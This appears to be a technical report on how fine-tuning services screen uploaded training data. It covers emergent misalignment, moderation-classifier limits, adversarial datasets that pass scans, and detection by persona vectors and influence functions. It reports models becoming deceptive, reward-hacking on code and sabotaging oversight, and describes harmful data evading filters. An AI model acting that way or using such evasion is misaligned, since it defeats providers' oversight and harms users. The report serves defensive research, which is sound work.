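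The researchers think the result may conflict with the persona selection model, because all the characters were human and writing about another person's tastes would seem to reveal little about one's own. However, characters who resembled the Assistant influenced it more. In one comparison, it adopted a habit of helpful characters in about 50% of conversations and a habit of dismissive characters in about 10%. The influence can be harmful. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1, run through OpenAI's service, the assistant learned from stories to give bad advice in certain situations, even though fewer than 2% of the stories showed anyone doing so.

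Vetter and colleagues found that the form of the data matters too. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misaligned persona features, and many of the results were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably misalign the models. But fine-tuning on the same content did change their behaviour after a model rewrote it as questions and answers. So a document about an evil character can be less dangerous as training data than a set of answers that mention no villain.

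Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. But training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, which means that much of the change came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the flawed code.

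Rao and colleagues question how well researchers have measured the effect. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with financial advice, safe examples also seemed to realign the model very quickly, and it then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the abrupt internal changes that earlier work had linked to it did not consistently accompany the bad behaviour.

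The starting model also affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and used them to partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The experiments that altered persona features are good evidence that these features help cause misalignment. But providers can't yet use those results to predict which datasets will activate the features, because the form of the text, the length of the answers and the base model also matter.

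### Differences between training methods

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned in many of the subjects they tested, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A grader returns only a score, which carries far less information than a written reply, so the researchers suspect that broad misalignment is easy to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it.

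Under reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without earlier safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, but safety training made no meaningful difference in the supervised experiments on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it has written itself.

Rewards can also cause narrower damage. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues cite other work in which apparently harmless rewards led to misalignment.

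Supervised training on another model's replies can misalign a model more than training on its own. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that made such answers seem acceptable. When they tested the model with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training data and 21.6% if another model had. Using a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable safeguard.

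### Training a model against its own beliefs

Fine-tuning a model on false answers can make it broadly misaligned, even when nobody could be hurt by following them. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues sorted wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels, from nearly right to absurd, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each level separately. For models trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most extreme, while their general abilities hardly suffered.

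The researchers connect this to what the model believes. To measure belief, they compared the probabilities the model gave to true and false answers in multiple-choice questions. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to detect whether it represents a statement as true. The less the base model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The trained model gave the wrong answers to open-ended questions, but it still assigned higher probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Activation along the persona vectors for dishonesty and overconfidence also rose, as the persona account would predict for an Assistant that keeps asserting what it does not believe.

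A further experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts that the base model firmly held, the researchers wrote one dataset that asserted a false version and another that described a coherent world in which the false version was true. Both datasets taught the model to state the falsehood, but the one describing a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the plain assertions, those that still represented the true fact more strongly tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions).

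Content filters flagged almost none of this data. Llama Guard, a moderation classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any of the false-fact datasets, and GPT-4o acting as a judge flagged at most 1.2%. By contrast, both flagged between 76% and 99% of datasets with overtly harmful medical or financial advice. Persona vectors, which can also measure the traits present in a dataset before training, did respond to the falsehoods but could not distinguish the more damaging datasets from the milder ones.

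Honest customers often teach models new facts, and a correct update can contradict what the base model learned. If the shoe shop had once been famous for accepting returns within sixty days, every reply about its new thirty-day rule might conflict with the base model's knowledge. The experiments don't establish that such an update would do noticeable harm. They covered only LoRA training on Qwen and Gemma models, and did not test events from after a model's training. But the results give a provider reason to check whether a model believes a new fact, as well as whether it repeats it.

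### What a screener would need to know

The provider has some of the information that the rows lack. It knows the base model, any earlier fine-tuning done through its service, the training settings and, in reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader. It can also run the customer's questions through the base model and check how far the uploaded replies differ from the answers that model would give or the claims it treats as true. A reviewer who sees only the text uses none of this information, and neither does a moderation classifier that gives the text the same score regardless of which model will be trained on it.

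To judge the risk of subliminal learning, the provider would need to know whether a model wrote the replies, which model, and what instructions or training it had received. The provider could ask the customer, but an attacker could lie, and an honest customer might not know what its contractor used. If the customer generated the replies on the provider's own service, the provider might find them in any records it had kept.

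The remaining questions are about how the replies relate to the world. To answer them, a provider would have to read each reply together with its request, then ask what kind of assistant would give all of those replies. It may also need facts from outside the file. When the shop's assistant refuses a return because thirty days have passed, the reply is honest if the limit is thirty days but a lie if it is sixty. The text is the same in both cases, so the provider could tell them apart only by finding out the shop's policy.

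## Scanning the uploaded data row by row

The cheapest way to screen a customer's file is to run a moderation classifier over every row and count the flags. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes providers' safeguards as scanning the training data and rejecting any dataset with too much flagged content. The scan works well on openly harmful examples, but it misses data whose harm falls outside the classifier's categories or is visible only across many rows. It also sometimes rejects harmless files.

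### From a row to a flag

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a moderation classifier that outside developers can use for free. It returns a score for each of 13 categories, though not the same 13 as in OpenAI's test of finished models. For example, it includes graphic violence and non-threatening harassment but leaves out propaganda and sensitive data. It has no category for deception either.

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is the classifier's confidence that the text contains that kind of content. A score above a set threshold produces a flag. In OpenAI's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the first score produces a flag. OpenAI keeps its thresholds private, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out, but anyone with the scores can apply their own. That paper uses the highest of the 13 scores as an overall score, so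 a text counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* used a very strict cut-off of 0.001. The war-film frame would exceed it for self-harm, with a score of 0.0011, although OpenAI does not flag the frame for that.

A classifier's confidence is different from the severity of the content. A classifier may be almost certain that one text mentions a minor injury and much less certain that another contains a veiled death threat. Microsoft limits training data by severity, so its rule and one based on OpenAI's confidence scores could give different results for the same row.

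The provider also has to decide what text to score. Suppose a customer of the shoe shop threatens an employee and the assistant replies calmly. If the classifier scores the whole conversation, it may flag the row for the threat, although the shop wants the model to learn the calm reply. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. Scoring only the replies would avoid some of these errors, but it would miss replies that are harmful only because of the question, such as "Yes, that's a safe dose."

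OpenAI's classifier is more accurate in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. The measure averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 1. On OpenAI's text-only test from September 2024, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for instructions on self-harm. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the measure also tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test data. Still, the classifier scored lower on the kinds of instruction that a provider would most want to keep out of a training file.

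The false positive rate can vary widely between customers' files, and none of these figures gives the rate for a particular file. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's moderation classifier. After extra training, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts in plain wording but 37.3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. The original version flagged 1.6% of those XSTest prompts, but it caught an average of 30% of the harmful examples across 24 other benchmarks.

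Providers can hardly adjust the threshold on some classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient* (2026) examined a moderation model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of the model's scores (99.8%) were almost exactly zero or one, so there were few values in between where a threshold could separate doubtful cases from clear ones. When the researchers capped the false positive rate at 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall.

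### From flags to a decision on the file

Once the classifier has flagged some rows, the provider can reject the job, as OpenAI and Microsoft sometimes do, or remove those rows and train on the rest. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company excludes pictures of people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) from training. A job can still fail if moderation skips too many images, according to a message that a customer in the forum thread *Vision Finetuning failure* received.

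The simplest rule would reject any file with at least one flagged row. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of clean rows, and its errors are independent. A clean file of n rows then passes with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 rows this is about 37%, so the provider would reject 63% of such files. The rejection rate would be 1% for clean ten-row files and 86% for clean files as long as the shoe shop's. To reject no more than 1% of clean 1,000-row files, the provider would need a classifier that wrongly flags at most about one clean row in 100,000.

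Requiring more flags helps a great deal. The table below shows three rules applied to a file of 2,000 rows. The last column is for a file in which a contractor has planted ten openly harmful rows, assuming the classifier has an 80% chance of catching each one.

| Rule | Clean files rejected | Files with ten bad rows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| At least seven flags | 0.5% | 97% |
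| Flags on more than 1% of rows | Almost none | Almost none |

A rule based on the share of flagged rows treats large and small files more evenly, but it allows more bad rows in larger files. At a limit of 1%, the shop's file could contain up to 20 flagged rows. The contractor's ten would pass even if the classifier caught all of them, because clean rows would add only about two more flags. This is a serious weakness, since ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues. The middle rule does much better here, though seven is the right number only for this file length and error rate. A provider could instead calculate how many false flags to expect in each file and investigate any clear excess.

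These calculations assume independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster by subject. A file of crime stories or medical notes may set off the same false alarm on many rows. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the rows in one of every 100 clean files and none in the other 99. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the one-flag rule now rejects 1% of clean files of 1,000 rows instead of 63%. The 1% share rule, which almost never rejected a clean file before, now rejects the same 1%. The customers with those files would probably be rejected every time they tried.

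Customers' reports suggest this sort of clustering, although they concern images rather than text. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complained that OpenAI had wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of industrial pictures, but later noticed that some accidentally included human faces, so some of the flagged pictures probably did break the rules. Another customer in the thread counted about 100 errors in 22,000 images, or 0.5%. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly and said the error messages had been vague on purpose, to prevent abuse.

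Some customers need the rows that a classifier flags. Ayala (2025) described a Microsoft fine-tuning job that failed with a count of 70 under violence in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Ayala's organisation couldn't solve the problem by deleting the rows, because they were essential to a classifier it was building. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models. Ayala asked whether it could change the training check as well, but nobody had answered on the page.

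An error rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic, especially if the provider moderates with a general-purpose model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) tested several such models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, flagged 28.1% with one kind of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%, so the share of posts flagged depends heavily on the model.

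In *GradShield*, a paper on a different way of scoring rows, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) doubt that any fixed threshold can work well across customers' files, because the files vary so much and the provider doesn't know their contents in advance. They think it would be impractical to label a sample from each file to set a separate threshold for it.

### What the scan catches

A classifier does best on openly harmful rows, such as a request for help with a crime followed by step-by-step instructions. In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Llama Guard and GPT-4o flagged most of the overtly harmful advice. Each of the three rules in the table would reject a file made up mostly of such rows.

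The scan would therefore stop the simplest attack in the early literature, in which a customer uploads only a handful of explicitly harmful examples. It also protects honest customers. If the shop's chat logs contained abuse that its staff had overlooked, a message identifying the flagged rows could help them find it before training. Since the scan needs neither a training run nor a human reader, a provider has little reason to leave it out, even if it catches only careless attackers.

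Classifiers that catch openly harmful data can still miss other kinds of harmful data. The same two classifiers missed nearly all of the false statements that made models misaligned in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues likewise cite studies in which Llama Guard, OpenAI's classifier and a third tool, MD-Judge, failed to find harmless-looking rows that weaken a model's refusals.

### Eight adversarial datasets

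In an appendix to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini report running their eight adversarial datasets through OpenAI's public moderation classifier. It flagged no rows in most of them. The datasets included insecure code, encoded text and output from a misaligned teacher model, and the researchers had confirmed that each one produced a model that gave harmful answers under the right conditions.

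The classifier flagged 10.75% of the rows in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset of prompts and answers for training helpful assistants. Of the eight adversarial datasets, the two that contained material adapted from HelpSteer had the most flags. In one of these two, only 1% of the rows were adversarial, and the classifier flagged none of them. One flagged row was a passage about why people fear death, with a question about what death is.

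If that mixed file had 1,000 rows, a reviewer who read every flagged one would have read about 106 harmless rows and none of the ten adversarial ones. A high count of flags can therefore come entirely from the harmless part of a file. This doesn't prove that the classifier did worse than chance, because a check that flagged 10.75% of rows at random would also have missed all ten about a third of the time.

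No threshold on the share of flagged rows would have sorted these files correctly. A limit of 5% would have rejected HelpSteer, which is harmless, and accepted every adversarial dataset that had no flagged rows. It would also have rejected the mixed file, but only because of its HelpSteer rows. A limit above 10.75% would have accepted HelpSteer, but it still wouldn't have caught any of the unflagged adversarial datasets.

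The results show that several quite different kinds of data can pass the scan and still produce a harmful model. But they can't be used to estimate what share of all attacks a moderation classifier would miss, since the researchers chose their attacks partly because each row looked harmless alone.

The researchers trained all their models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, including one on HelpSteer, so OpenAI accepted HelpSteer data even though its public classifier flagged it at a high rate. Like the rejected file in *Fine-tuning blocked*, this suggests that OpenAI's private check on uploaded files does more than count the public classifier's flags. If so, the appendix tested a simple moderation scan rather than OpenAI's full check, although the adversarial files got past both.

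### Harm that no single row contains

Better classifiers would catch some of what current ones miss. Within a single row, a security tool or an expert could find a flaw in a piece of code, and a medical expert could find a dangerous dose in an answer. The moderation classifier misses these problems because it has no category for them, and a provider could add checks for the subjects its customers work in.

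*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows that attackers can covertly introduce harmful behaviour using data that looks harmless. This method got past the detection systems on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In general, if the harm lies only in the pattern across many examples, a check that judges each example alone cannot detect it, however accurate the check is.

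Some unfair treatment is visible only when rows are compared. Suppose the shoe shop lets its staff decide whether to accept returns that are a few days late. The file contains 200 conversations about such returns, half with customers from the north of the city and half with customers from the south. The assistant accepts 90 of the 100 northern requests and 10 of the 100 southern ones. A model trained on this file could learn to treat southerners worse, even though every reply is polite and within the shop's rules.

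A fair file, in which the assistant accepts 50 requests from each side, contains the same four kinds of row as the unfair one: an acceptance or a refusal, for a northerner or a southerner. A row-by-row check that allows all four kinds will pass both files, and one that flags any of them will also flag rows in the fair file. A better classifier would have the same problem, because the evidence of unfairness is in the proportions and not in any one conversation.

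However, this argument applies only to checks that judge each row alone. A provider that counted acceptances by district would see the unfairness at once, but it would first have to know what to count. If each conversation had 50 features worth comparing, there would be 1,225 pairs of features, and a test that raised a false alarm for 1% of unrelated pairs would report about 12 patterns in an innocent file. Looking across rows can therefore find things that a row-by-row check cannot, but it brings back the problem of false positives.

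The argument also does not establish how much harm an attacker can hide this way, or how often anyone tries. In the Institute's test, the approach worked against a real service in early 2025. A provider can still examine the fine-tuned model and monitor its use, since neither depends on finding a bad row in the file.

More elaborate treatment of the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that behaviour they planted through training data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

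Weakened refusals differ because each row may contribute something measurable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's greater willingness to comply to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, some of which contribute more than others. A moderation classifier would score each of the shoe shop's polite answers near zero, and adding up the scores would not reveal the problem, because they measure how harmful the text looks. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the harm a model learns from the text. A provider could still score rows one at a time for learned harm, but the scores would have to depend on the model it is about to train.

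## Predicting from the data how the model will change

The provider has the base model that the shoe shop wants to train, so before starting the job it can run the shop's file through that model and estimate how training would change it. Some methods use the model's activations as it processes the answers in the file, and others calculate how each row would change the weights. Both kinds can flag harmless-looking data that a moderation classifier passes, but most of these methods require the provider to decide in advance which change to look for.

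### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It starts from a description of a trait, such as dishonesty, in ordinary language. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows the same steps with small changes:

1. Write one set of instructions that asks the model to show the trait and another that asks for the opposite.
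2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, a model told to be evil might suggest keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.
3. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended character and whether it is coherent, and discard answers that score too low on either.
4. For each remaining answer, record the activations at one layer of the model, averaged over the words of the answer.
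5. Average these over all answers that show the trait, do the same for the opposite answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

The persona vector is the difference between the two averages, v = h⁺ − h⁻. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers for each trait before filtering.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) for dishonest answers and (2, 2) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a vector of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8).

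The method can fail if the model refuses to play the role it is given, because then no answers pass the filter. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard protocol could not extract some directions, but that a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. A provider with several versions of its model could do the same.

### The projection difference

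To screen a file, Chen, Arditi and colleagues measure how much further its answers lie along the vector than the answers the base model would have given to the same prompts. For a file of n rows, this is

ΔP = (1/n) Σ v · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the customer's answer, yᵢ′ is the base model's own answer, and a(x, y) is the average activation over an answer. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With the vector above and three invented rows:

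| Row | Customer's answer | Along v | Base model's answer | Along v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (1, 1.5) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The average is 0.4, so training on this file should make the model somewhat more dishonest. The second row shows why the subtraction matters. The customer's answer in that row lies furthest along the vector, but the base model would have answered in nearly the same way, so training on it would change the model little.

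An average can hide a few bad rows. If the ten rows that a contractor planted in the shop's file each had a difference of 3, and the other 1,990 averaged zero, the average for the whole file would be only 0.015. The provider would also have to look at the rows with the highest differences.

### How well the projections predict

Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a vector and how strongly it then showed the trait. That movement can be measured only after training, but the projection difference is meant to estimate it from the data. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also describes the vectors as predicting and controlling the personality changes that follow narrow fine-tuning.

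In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested how well the projection difference ranks individual rows. They used the same two models and four files. Half of each file was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed the highest-scoring rows, retrained the model and had another model judge how evil or sycophantic its answers were.

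For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference worked well on the opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. It was less reliable on the mathematics, where the rows have little obvious connection with evil. For sycophancy, it was the best of the four methods on the opinions and medical advice. The researchers think the subtraction helped there because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning.

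Llama Guard and GPT-4o had almost entirely missed the false facts, but these facts projected further than their true versions along the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

A provider would still struggle to set a threshold. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected 20 datasets of wrong answers, covering four subjects and five levels of wrongness, using Qwen2.5-7B. Within each subject, the dishonesty score generally rose with wrongness (the median rank correlation was 0.80). But baseline scores differed between subjects, and the sports scores stayed below zero at every level of wrongness. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment measured after training, although the machiavellianism score had a correlation of 0.78. These were plain projections, and subtracting the projections of the base model's own answers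 might remove some of the difference between subjects.

### Simulating the training

Another approach imitates the effect of fine-tuning on the file without changing the base model's weights. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run each row through the base model, record the activations at the row's last token (a word or part of one), and average them over the file. They then multiply this average by a number α, which sets the strength, and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions.

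They tried this on data that shifted a model's preferences without appearing to mention them. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target when asked for a favourite animal, leader or place:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
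| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and GPT-4o, given the same data, predicted no bias in any of the four cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in three, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, when it almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced that preference by nearly the same amount, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general.

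The results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried a range of values for α and took the best result as the prediction, but a provider would have to choose α without knowing the outcome. The files also contained only biased rows, and the researchers expect mixed files to be harder to predict from.

The simulation for the panda data took 449 seconds on one GPU (a processor used to train AI models), compared with 2,519 seconds for training. The time saved is useful, but for a job this small the provider could train the model and test it. Prediction is more valuable when training is expensive or when the provider wants to find the rows responsible for a change in the model.

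### Influence functions

Training data attribution estimates how much each row contributes to something the model does. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without each row in turn, but that would take 2,000 training runs for the shop's file. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **z** is one training row, made up of a prompt and an answer.
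- **θ** is the list of the model's weights after training.
- **φ** is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model gives to a particular dishonest answer.
- **∇φ(θ)** is the gradient of φ, which lists how fast φ changes as each weight increases. The **ᵀ** lays this list out as a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
- **L(z, θ)** is the model's loss on the row, −log p(y | x), and **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of that loss.
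- **H** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. **H⁻¹** is its inverse.

The formula comes from giving one row, z, a small extra weight ε in the average loss. Ideal training ends at the minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. The extra weight moves this minimum. For the gradient to be zero at the new point, the change in the model's weights, Δθ, must approximately satisfy HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0. The model's weights therefore change by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and multiplying this by ∇φ(θ)ᵀ gives the change in the behaviour, εI(z). Removing a row from a file of n rows corresponds to ε = −1/n.

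Suppose a model had only one weight, with ∇φ = 3, H = 2 and ∇L = −0.4. The influence would be −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. This is positive, so the row strengthens the behaviour, and removing the row from the shop's file would lower φ by about 0.6/2,000, or 0.0003.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which isn't true of language models. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, since it has a row and a column for every weight. Researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, and then check the scores by retraining.

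Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, made this check on OLMo 3 7B, an open model. After training on bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the rows that WildGuard, a moderation classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

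So influence scores contain information that harmfulness ratings don't. But a fall from 45% to 40% would not make the model safe, and a model trained on only the low-influence rows still became misaligned. When every row in a file gives bad advice, as here, the provider would do better to reject the job than to delete the worst rows.

Influence functions usually explain behaviour that someone has already seen. Paulo and colleagues, for example, took their test answers from the model after it had become misaligned. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a fine-tuned model's harmful answer and uses a related method to find the rows responsible. The method identified 250 openly harmful rows among 5,000 almost perfectly, while most other gradient-based methods did poorly. It could help a provider investigate a complaint, but a provider screening a new file does not yet have a harmful answer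 to start from.

One way around this is to use harmful answers from elsewhere. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient of each training example with the gradients of known unsafe answers. They also left out the Hessian and calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the model, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of the data most similar to the unsafe answers. An automated attack on refusals succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the remaining data than against models trained on all of it. Filtering with an AI judge helped less.

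The same method was less consistent on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. It separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model. Both models had already become misaligned, and they had produced the harmful answers used for comparison, so neither figure shows how well the method would work before training.

### Concept Influence

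An influence function that starts from one answer can favour training rows that share the answer's incidental subjects. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cookery.

Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction v in the model's activations, such as a persona vector. In the formula above, φ becomes v · a(x, θ), which measures how far the activations on a test prompt x lie along v. The score then estimates how much a row would strengthen the trait, whatever words the model used to express it. For the revenge example, the new scores pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

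Kowal and colleagues also show how this relates to the projection difference. If the provider ignores the Hessian and the terms that connect the weights with the activations, it only has to estimate whether training on a row would push the activations along v. It can roughly estimate that push from the gap between the customer's answer and the base model's answer. Projecting this gap onto v gives the row's projection difference. An even simpler method, the vector filter, projects only the customer's answer onto v.

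| Method | What it uses | Time for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Activations on the customer's answers | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the base model's own answers | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Gradients and the Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, the Hessian and a concept vector | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. At these speeds, the shop's 2,000 rows would take less than five minutes with the projection difference and about 39 minutes with Concept Influence. Both would take longer on a larger model.

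In the retraining tests on all four files with Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence identified the rows responsible for the evil trait better than ordinary influence functions. Its advantage over methods that need less compute was clearest when the training data was very different from the test questions, as with the mathematics mistakes, on which the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

The order changed on real conversations, where the vector filter did best. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant, a public collection written by people, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

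The projection difference is the more practical first check for a provider because it takes little compute and needs only the base model. Kowal and colleagues, by contrast, took the test answers for both gradient methods from a model that had already been fine-tuned. If a model fails a later test, the provider could then use Concept Influence to find the rows responsible.

### Forecasts by an AI reader

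*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of training without using activations or gradients. GPT-5 searches a 1,000-row file and reports patterns that might corrupt the model. A reader model scores how coherently the file pushes towards each type of failure, such as deception, and the highest of these scores measures the file's general push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines the scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the base model already shows it.

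The researchers fitted this forecaster on 12 weaker models, then tested it on new datasets and five stronger models, including GPT-4.1. The task was to predict whether fine-tuning would increase a failure more than harmless fine-tuning does. The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, while 17 leading models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. An error rate of 30.3% would be too high for automatic rejection, but the forecaster could help a provider decide which jobs to examine more closely.

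The forecasts also helped find suspect rows in UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing those rows reduced misalignment on multiple-choice tests in most comparisons. But in longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the model trained on the filtered data was not clearly better than one trained on the full dataset.

### Traits that nobody named

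A persona vector measures only the trait someone chose. If the shop's file taught the assistant to refuse late returns from customers in the south, the vectors for evil and dishonesty might not detect this, because each reply is polite and within the rules. The provider could add more vectors, but each would produce its own false alarms.

A vector may also represent a narrower trait than its name suggests. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used several methods to extract directions for risk-taking from four small open models. Directions based on a model's choices in one gambling task strongly affected its behavior in that task but had only 7% as much effect in another. These were not the usual kind of persona vector, but the result is a reason to test a vector in varied situations before relying on it.

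Kowal and colleagues found one way to avoid naming the behaviour. In a toy model with 33 million weights, they looked for internal features that appeared only after fine-tuning, and used them to find the rows that taught a triggered behaviour. They didn't need to know the trigger, but they had to train the model first.

### Answers that the base model would not have written

The projection difference compares the customer's answers with the base model's, so it includes every difference between them. The shop's staff may write shorter and blunter replies than the model would, so the file could score high for rudeness even if no customer had ever complained. If another AI model wrote the answers, its habits could have a similar effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that one of their sycophancy scores reflected the instructions for generating the data, which included never qualifying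 a claim. They could compare each false dataset with a true one written in the same way, but a provider has no matching dataset for a customer's file.

A high score can also be a false alarm. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written stories that strongly activated misaligned persona features but did not reliably misalign a model, so a customer's collection of crime stories could score high without being harmful.

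Gradient scores also depend on the model used to compute them. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to others. This gives providers an advantage, because they can run the check on the exact model they will train, while outside researchers can only use an open model as a substitute.

The same dependence makes the published results hard to apply to a provider's own models. Most of the experiments used open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. OpenAI's researchers have found persona features in GPT-4o that influence its behaviour, so similar directions exist in larger closed models. But screening requires showing that a customer's file will move the model along such a direction, which is harder than showing that the direction controls the model.

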